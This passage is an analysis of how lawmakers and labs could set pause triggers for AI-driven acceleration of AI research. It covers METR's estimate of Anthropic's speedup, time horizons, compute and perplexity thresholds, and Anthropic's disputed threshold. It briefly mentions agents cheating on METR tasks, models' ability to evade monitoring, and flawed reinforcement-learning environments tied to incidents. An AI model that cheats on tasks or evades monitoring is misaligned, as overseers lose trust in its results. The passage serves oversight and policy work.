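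None of these three measures speed. The figures on computing power could still help resolve the dispute between METR and Tadepalli if they separate experiments from final training runs. So far nobody outside has verified these figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

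### The error beside a twofold threshold

Anthropic's rate-based threshold is a doubling, which is near the middle of METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40%. That probability accounts only for the scatter in the scores. The central estimate ranges from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the choice of models and starting dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

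A trigger that counted only AI's contribution would require another uncertain estimate, AI's share of the speedup. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At the ends of the interval, the same share gives 1.4 and 2.4. If AI's share is 50%, the central figure drops to 1.45.

With errors this large, the standard of proof matters more than the threshold. Suppose two rules both set the threshold at 2, and future estimates are as imprecise, in proportion, as METR's. If a regulator may order a pause only when the whole 95% interval lies above 2, the central estimate has to reach about 2.5 before the regulator can act. If developers must instead pause unless they can rule out a doubling, a central estimate of 1.4 is enough to require one. Under the second rule, Anthropic would have had to stop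 in November, given METR's estimate.

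## When does an AI system count as doing research on its own?

Drafters who find a doubled pace of progress too hard to measure could base the trigger on autonomy instead. Testers would then only have to examine what one AI system can do without people, not how fast a whole laboratory is moving. But research involves several kinds of work, and a system can do some of them alone while needing constant help with others.

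### The steps of research

Researchers in an AI laboratory choose a question, design, code and run an experiment, interpret the results, and decide whether to use the finding in the next model. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of this work AI could take over. All of them expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging. High-level planning took up relatively little of their time, but they considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

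| Step | Expected difficulty of automating it, 2024 | Evidence from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Harder | People still set OpenAI's research priorities |
| Designing and building experiments | Easier for prototypes and debugging, unclear for making systems efficient | OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference |
| Running experiments | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organising large training runs | OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs |
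| Interpreting results | Harder | Models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |
| Deciding what enters the next model | No separate rating | People at OpenAI decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy |

The two percentages come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) and fit what Owen's interviewees expected. Scoring philosophical arguments is only a distant proxy for interpreting experiments, so the evidence on that step is weak.

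The steps differ so much that the wording of a rule matters a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company reported that its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two statements are compatible because an intern may ask for help. The September system would have set off a trigger that required research "under human direction", but nothing in either statement would have set off one that required research without it.

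### When a person only approves

Suppose a law requires a pause once AI systems conduct research "without human decision". A laboratory's agents propose 120 experiments a day, and an employee spends eight hours approving them, taking four minutes to read each summary and click "approve". The laboratory complies with the law because a person has decided on every experiment. But the research still goes as fast as the agents can propose it, since the laboratory can hire a second approver if proposals pile up.

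The employee might rarely refuse the agents' proposals because they are good, or because the employee isn't really evaluating them. An inspector could find out which by planting flawed proposals among the real ones. If the employee approves eighteen out of twenty flawed proposals, the agents are effectively making the decisions. Even a careful approver wouldn't necessarily slow the research, since checking a plan takes much less time than thinking of one. Approval is still worth requiring because a careful approver might stop a dangerous experiment, but that doesn't justify counting the research as human.

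### How testers measure a time horizon

The best-known measure related to autonomy is the time horizon. It describes how difficult a task an AI system can do, though people often take it to mean how long the system can work alone. When an agent succeeds at a task that would take a person two hours, it usually finishes in far less time.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs four hours and another nine, the task counts as six hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

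Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

The number k sets how steeply the curve falls. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the chance of success is 50%. With k equal to 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on a task of two and a half hours and a 20% chance on a task of forty hours.

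The 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which the agent's reliability varies greatly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Among tasks that took people between ninety minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laboratory therefore could not make up for a 50% success rate just by running the agent again.

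METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They are self-contained, a program can usually mark the answers, and the people METR times know little about the project, like new employees. Time horizons are much shorter on real work. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on delegated research is probably around two or three hours, compared with about a working week for the best public models on METR's tasks.

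Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate. Naam uses other benchmark scores to estimate the best models' horizon on METR's tasks as of 1 September, and gets 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal work (about twelve minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Some of the remaining gap may come from staff giving agents tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how much real research a laboratory can hand over to AI.

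### Running out of long tasks

The estimates have become less certain as models have improved:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

To find the point where an agent fails half the time, testers need many tasks that it fails. When METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were long, according to the news site tokenfeed. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that for long tasks, the time a human would need is more often a guess. METR published the result in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

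In its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

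The results were different on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Designing tests is part of AI research, so this is better evidence about autonomy than another long coding task would be. It is also harder to turn into a trigger, because the score depends on what METR's staff find useful.

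Laboratories are also running out of tests built from their own research. In 2024, six of Owen's eight interviewees predicted that AI would significantly accelerate AI research if it could solve tasks like those in a proposed test of debugging graphics-chip code. By 2026, Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview on three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than forty hours, and the model passed two, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The result is impressive but imprecise, because with two passes in three attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 9% to 99%.

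A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it. It can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but not whether it has crossed a high one. The effect on a trigger set at a high threshold therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is below the threshold, they can't, and have to stop, but if a regulator must show that the model is above it, the regulator can't act.

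If a rule requires a pause at "90% on the current test", replacing the test with a harder version makes the rule more permissive. The drafter could tie the rule to one version, but would have to choose between an old test that models have nearly completed and a new one with few tasks and guessed times.

### Halting at two months

The LessWrong critics of OpenAI's Critical threshold proposed a halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. They reasoned that a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. They called the number somewhat arbitrary but argued that committing to something concrete matters more.

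METR (2026) counts a month as 167 working hours, so two months is 334 hours. A horizon of 40 hours would have to double about 3.1 times to reach that length (log₂(334 ÷ 40)). At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take eleven months, which means August 2027 counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, or October 2027 counting from METR's update.

Other assumptions give different dates:

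- If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, their pace before 2024, the line would be almost two years away, in the summer of 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, expected such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The November figures show no sign of it yet.
- If "two months" meant two months of clock time, or about 1,460 hours, the date would move back by almost eight months. The proposal's own estimate of roughly two years fits this reading better than the one in working hours, so the rule would have to say which it meant.
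- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That moves the date by more than four months in either direction.

The last finding is awkward for the proposal because the proposal relies on the length of horizons. The same analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, so analysts know how fast horizons are growing much better than they know how long horizons are.

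The line is also about twenty times the 16 hours at which METR's earlier suite became unreliable, and nobody knows whether the fitted curve holds that far out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks is much easier than going from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Outside the range from two to thirty minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This supports extending the trend a little way, but the data contain very few long tasks.

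Money alone would not solve this, because people would take too long to complete the tasks. Timing three people on each of thirty two-month tasks would take about 30,000 hours of work, or $3 million at $100 an hour, which a government could easily afford. But testers would also need tasks well beyond the two-month line that the agent would usually fail. If k is 1, the success rate falls to 20% at four times the horizon, or eight months in this case. While people spent eight months on those tasks, the horizon would grow almost fivefold at the current pace. Testers would therefore have to use estimated times or records of finished projects.

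A two-month horizon might not show autonomy in any case. Most projects that last months involve other people, and METR's tasks did not. METR points out that nobody knows whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a person's job entirely alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give, because none of its tasks tested the difference.

The line would probably also come late. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a horizon of about six months would be enough to double the pace of a company's research. METR found that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Anthropic's internal models were stronger than the public ones, and AI may not account for all of the doubling, but the guess still looks far too high. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude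 would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, before the horizon would reach two months.

A shorter horizon would be easier to measure, but models have already passed every length that the earlier suite could measure reliably, so a sixteen-hour threshold would require a halt now.

### Replacing people

A rule could instead compare AI with the people it might replace. The simplest version names a grade of researcher, such as an intern. One problem is that a developer can define the grade, measure its own system against it and announce that it has succeeded, as OpenAI did with its AI intern. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, again under human supervision, so a developer could reach that grade without testing whether the supervision was necessary. Grades also change over time, as lists of research tasks do.

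Matching a whole team is a more demanding test, and closer to how laboratories work. An inspectorate could give an AI system and a team of six the same problem, the same chips and two months, and have judges compare the results without knowing which was which. This contest would include the planning and division of labour that METR's tasks leave out. At $100 an hour per person, the team's pay would cost about $200,000 for each contest, so there would not be many. Five wins out of five would be good evidence that the AI system was better, because an equal competitor would do so well only 3% of the time, but three wins out of five would be almost no evidence.

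The most direct test is for a laboratory to withdraw its researchers from a project and see whether the work continues at the same pace. This would identify employees who only click to approve, because removing them would change nothing. The test would have to outlast the project's existing plans, since agents could spend the first weeks carrying out decisions that people had already made.

Running this test on a whole laboratory would create the situation a pause is supposed to prevent, in which AI improves AI and nobody is in charge. It would be safer on a small, isolated project, particularly if people could still watch the agents and shut them down but not advise them. The inspectorate could also remove people from one step at a time. If output held up when nobody checked the code but collapsed when nobody chose the questions, the inspectors would know that the research still depended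 on people to choose the questions, and could set the trigger at the point where people stopped doing so.

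## Can computing power serve as the trigger?

Lawmakers already use computing power as a threshold, partly because counting it takes only arithmetic, while tests of autonomy need tasks, judges and months of work. The thresholds are based on training computation, the total number of operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model.

### Thresholds in law

A regulator can count the operations in a training run in two ways and compare the answers. One way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 30,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 10^26 in total. The other is to calculate from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 400 billion weights that trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

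Developers calculate these figures before they reserve the chips, so a regulator can know in advance that a run will cross a threshold. Neither calculation requires judging how capable the model is.

| Law | Operations | What crossing the threshold requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
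| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report before release and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it |

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26 and imposes similar duties. Crossing the EU's threshold only creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can change the figure or designate models that fall below it. None of these laws requires a developer to pause.

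### Why a fixed number drifts

A count of operations measures the computation that goes into a model, but better algorithms produce more ability from the same computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed to match the ability of a 10^26 run would fall below the EU's lower threshold after about fifteen months and to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years.

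The drift speeds up if AI begins to improve algorithms faster:

| Years after lawmakers set the threshold | Operations needed to match a 10^26 run, at the usual pace | The same, if algorithms improve at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

These figures probably overstate the drift for small runs, since many of the largest gains in efficiency depend on scale. But the drift is still a serious problem for a pause trigger, because the stronger the self-improvement, the less computation a dangerous model needs. In Eth and Davidson's model, where the stock of chips stays fixed, a laboratory could go through a whole intelligence explosion without using more computation per training run.

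A trigger set at 10^26 training operations may already miss some models that advance the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the statement that many took "considerably less" and adds that the totals include reinforcement learning. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26.

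METR did not attribute Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in training compute, and a trigger set at 10^26 would have missed most of the models the company released in that period. If one of the largest models had set it off, it would have done so because of its size, not because of the pace of progress.

### Effective compute

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to account for better algorithms, but they would first have to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Effective compute adjusts the amount of training computation for that improvement. Anthropic defined it in its May 2025 policy by comparison with a baseline model. If a new model performs as well as the baseline would have with K times the training computation, effective compute has grown by a factor of K.

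Suppose a developer trains several models by the same method and finds that each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points to a test score. It then uses a better method to train a new model with twice the computation of one of the earlier models, and the new model scores 16 points higher. The old method would have needed about 40 times (10^1.6) the earlier model's computation to achieve that gain. Effective compute has therefore grown fortyfold, with a factor of two from extra computation and a factor of twenty from better algorithms.

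Anthropic used effective compute to schedule its tests. It required a new full assessment when effective compute had increased fourfold since the last one, and aimed to finish the assessment within about a month. It also planned to pause a training run if the model's effective compute reached that of an existing model that did not yet have the required security.

A schedule of this kind tightens automatically as progress speeds up, which is an advantage over both the calendar and a fixed number of operations. By the policy's estimates, training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, which together give a fourfold increase about every seven months. At twice that pace, the tests would come every three and a half months.

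The calculation is fragile, though. In the example, a 2-point margin of error in the score means growth could be anywhere from 25-fold to 63-fold. The result also depends on the test. If the model gained 20 points in coding but only 12 in science, effective compute would have grown a hundredfold measured by coding but only sixteenfold measured by science. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of coding, science and other relevant data, but called the method "an open research question". The baseline is also uncertain, because nobody has trained the old design at forty times its original size to check that the trend holds.

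Anthropic had no way to include improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The policy therefore also required new tests after six calendar months of such improvements. Anthropic used an "informal estimate" of threefold a year for these improvements. Multiplying that by the other two factors gave total growth of about 35-fold a year, and Anthropic set its upper threshold for AI research at two years' worth of this growth within one year, or roughly a thousandfold. With an informal estimate of twofold, the same reasoning would have put the threshold at about 550-fold, and with fourfold, at about 2,200-fold.

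Better data may not settle the matter soon. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

### Counting the chips that do research

A regulator could instead count the computing power that a laboratory uses for research, both to run the AI systems that do the research and to run their experiments. Existing laws count the computing power used to train a single model, which leaves out most of this.

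Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and buys no more for a year:

| Use | Chips at the start | Chips a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Training new models | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Running experiments | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Running AI researchers | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The AI workforce has at least quadrupled, while the computation available for training has fallen by a third. A threshold on training computation would make the laboratory look safer than it did the year before. Counting the chips that run AI researchers would show the change, and the laboratory's own scheduling software already records how each chip's time is used.

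To use such a count, a regulator would need rules for sorting the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose such rules, though their aim is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count a harmless activity than miss a harmful one, and they leave out activities that need little computation.

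That caution makes sense for a limit but would weaken a detector, which needs a separate figure for each use. If the laboratory above reported one total for training, experiments and AI researchers, it would report 60,000 chips in both years, and the total would not show the fourfold increase.

Even a separate count of chips used for AI researchers misses gains in efficiency. If the laboratory had kept that count at 5,000 but each chip did six times as much research, the workforce would have grown sixfold without the count changing. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that this is a major omission. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

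Tadepalli's model therefore multiplies the number of chips running AI by the research each can do, and measures the result in human researchers. Confusingly, he also calls this quantity "effective compute", so a rule that used the term without defining it could refer to either training models or the work they do afterwards. An inspector could estimate how much research each chip can do by recording how many chip-hours AI needs to finish a fixed set of research tasks. Chip counts and chip-hours per task together would be a much better indicator than training computation, although neither would show whether the extra research was producing better models.

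### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Another approach is to measure what training achieves and ignore how much computation it took. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

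> log-perplexity = −(sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)) ÷ number of tokens

Lower is better. At 0.70, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on a typical (geometric) average.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

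Unlike a count of operations, perplexity improves when algorithms improve, so a threshold based on it doesn't drift in the same way. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

It also detected a sharp acceleration. Pachocki published figures for 13 models, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's window would take eleven months at the old pace and less than seven weeks at the new one.

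That sevenfold speedup is measured against an unusually slow baseline, so it does not mean OpenAI's overall progress became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning models and other later training. He also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that the sample of unseen data was small.

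Analysts also can't tell from perplexity alone why it fell. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, although GPT-4.5 reached its score by being a larger model. If developers reported training computation alongside perplexity, analysts could calculate how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score, and so separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. They still could not tell whether people or AI had found the better algorithms.

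### Setting the limit

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges: perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, a score doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, scores don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Differences in how models split text into tokens can change the score a lot. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total log loss of 700. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the first scores 0.70 per token and the second scores 0.58, so the second appears to be far past Pachocki's window. Analysts can correct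 for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test data.

The unknown floor, the lowest score any model could reach, is a harder problem. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.60, moving from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes only a twentieth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Choosing 0.70 or 0.68 therefore means extrapolating from recent models, because nobody knows which score is dangerous.

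### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 summarised these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

His first objection is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

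Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the number worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but might miss subtler changes to the training data.

The third objection is that companies under a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

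Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit because they think it would slow development and that companies could add other limits later. However, they acknowledge that it could miss self-improvement. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, and perplexity would not change during that training.

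Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to estimate the last of these.

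## Has Anthropic's threshold already been crossed?

In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. That Friday, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The disagreement is partly about evidence that Anthropic keeps confidential, but much of it comes from the threshold's ambiguous wording.

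### The February and August reports

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR criticised the weak staff survey and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no", a small error that matters more when a survey has few respondents.

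METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence. Its own tests had found no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It also prepared an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate.

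Anthropic reworded the threshold on 8 July to add the comparison with its own past progress. Five weeks later, it published the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. The company was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

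Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems.

The confidential version of the August report was less definite, according to METR disclosures recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have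 been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic could reasonably answer "probably not", because its best estimate was below 2 and it suspected that even this was too high. But the public version left out the "probably", so readers could not tell that a very small error in the estimate would reverse the answer.

### The estimates published in the autumn

The published figures then rose. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and that the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. METR's November estimate, which included newer internal models, was 1.9. On their own, these figures suggest a gradual approach to the threshold, but Anthropic's private estimate had been just below 2 since August. The figures may not all measure the same thing.

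Outside checks at the time of a release are also much less extensive than METR's eleven-week investigation. METR's (2026) assessment of Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

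METR's November review of the August risk report drew on the confidential version and on data from its longer investigation. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July, the date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

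Anthropic's statement to investors appeared in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is based on the version available in late October. By its account, the core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it, and the company did not intend to slow down alone. So Anthropic's own strategy would lead it to cross the threshold it was warning investors about.

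The warning is weak evidence that Anthropic thought a crossing was likely, because companies list many unlikely events in such filings, partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned. Still, "imminently" is a strong word for a routine disclosure, and it suggests that Anthropic was much closer to the threshold than "not yet" had suggested in August.

### Twice as fast as what?

"Twice as fast" has two meanings in this dispute. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while Benzinga's account of the August report compares it with the progress Anthropic would be making now if AI contributed little to its research.

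AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But the faster period in METR's analysis began in October 2025, so Anthropic was already in it at the start of AP's comparison.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be double both the past rate and the imagined AI-free rate, so the smaller multiple decides. The first row below is METR's main estimate. The others show how that estimate would change under different assumptions:

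| Comparison for Anthropic's pace since October 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Its fastest sustained pace, if that was a fifth above the average | 1.6 |
| Its present pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the speedup | 1.6 |
| Its present pace without AI, if AI caused half of the speedup | 1.3 |
| Its present pace without AI, if that had fallen a fifth below the old average | 2.4 |

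In the third row, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, so without AI the pace would have risen to 1.18 times the old one. The present pace is 1.6 times what it would have been without AI.

If the last row is closest to the truth, the July revision keeps Anthropic below its threshold, because progress is still only 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic made that revision to exclude AI that merely offsets a slowdown, but in this case AI would offset the slowdown and also make progress faster than it was before.

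### Which earlier rate?

METR compared recent progress with an average over nineteen months, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. The fastest stretch of a period is at least as fast as the period's average, so if analysts keep METR's whole baseline period, following the policy can only lower the multiple or leave it unchanged.

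The effect could be large. If the fastest stretch was a fifth faster than the average, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the average to count as a doubling. The bell curve that gives about a 40% chance that the true multiple exceeds 2 gives only about a 7% chance that it exceeds 2.4.

The baseline should arguably also be shorter, because Claude was writing a growing share of Anthropic's code during 2025, so some of METR's baseline may already include significant help from AI. If analysts removed 2025 and progress in 2024 turned out to be slower, the multiple would rise. But that would leave only ten months, and the policy requires at least three generations of models without defining a generation. Anthropic released Claude 3 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in those ten months, which could count as one, two or three generations.

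Even careful readers describe the baseline differently. Cotra writes that METR compared the latest year with the previous twelve months, but Bot Mutiny gives the period as March 2024 to October 2025.

The policy doesn't clearly specify whose progress counts either. It refers to "AI aggregate capabilities", which could mean those of the whole industry. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, so on that reading Anthropic is well short of the threshold. Counting only Anthropic's models seems more natural, since the purpose is to decide whether those models are "highly capable". But the word "aggregate" is a problem for that reading too, because METR's main estimate covers only well-specified tasks. If progress on messier work has sped up less, the rate of aggregate progress has not doubled even when the rate on the benchmark index has.

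### Does expected progress count?

Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to be crossed. By 15 July 2026, the company had seen about nine and a half months of faster progress. If "observe" requires a full year, the July models could have crossed the threshold only if Anthropic expected a doubling.

"Expect" could refer to the models Anthropic already has. On this reading, the company crosses the threshold if it believes those models will double the pace once its researchers use them fully, even though the benchmark trend does not show it yet. This reading would fit a policy meant to classify particular models.

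It could also refer to any forecast of doubled progress. Without a time limit, that reading makes the threshold almost meaningless, because a company that expected doubled progress in 2035 would meet it today. With a limit of a few months, the reading would be a sensible way to avoid raising the alarm too late. Anthropic would then already have met the threshold when it told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently" double progress, if it thought a doubling within that time was more likely than not. But "may" asserts only a possibility, so the filing does not establish that Anthropic thought so.

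Cotra's conclusion is easiest to defend if forecasts count. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, and an acceleration of 1.9 needs to grow only slightly to reach 2. If only observed progress counts, her case depends on reading METR's "about twice" as exactly twice, even though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3. Anthropic's August position is strongest if only observed progress counts and the comparison is with its fastest earlier period.

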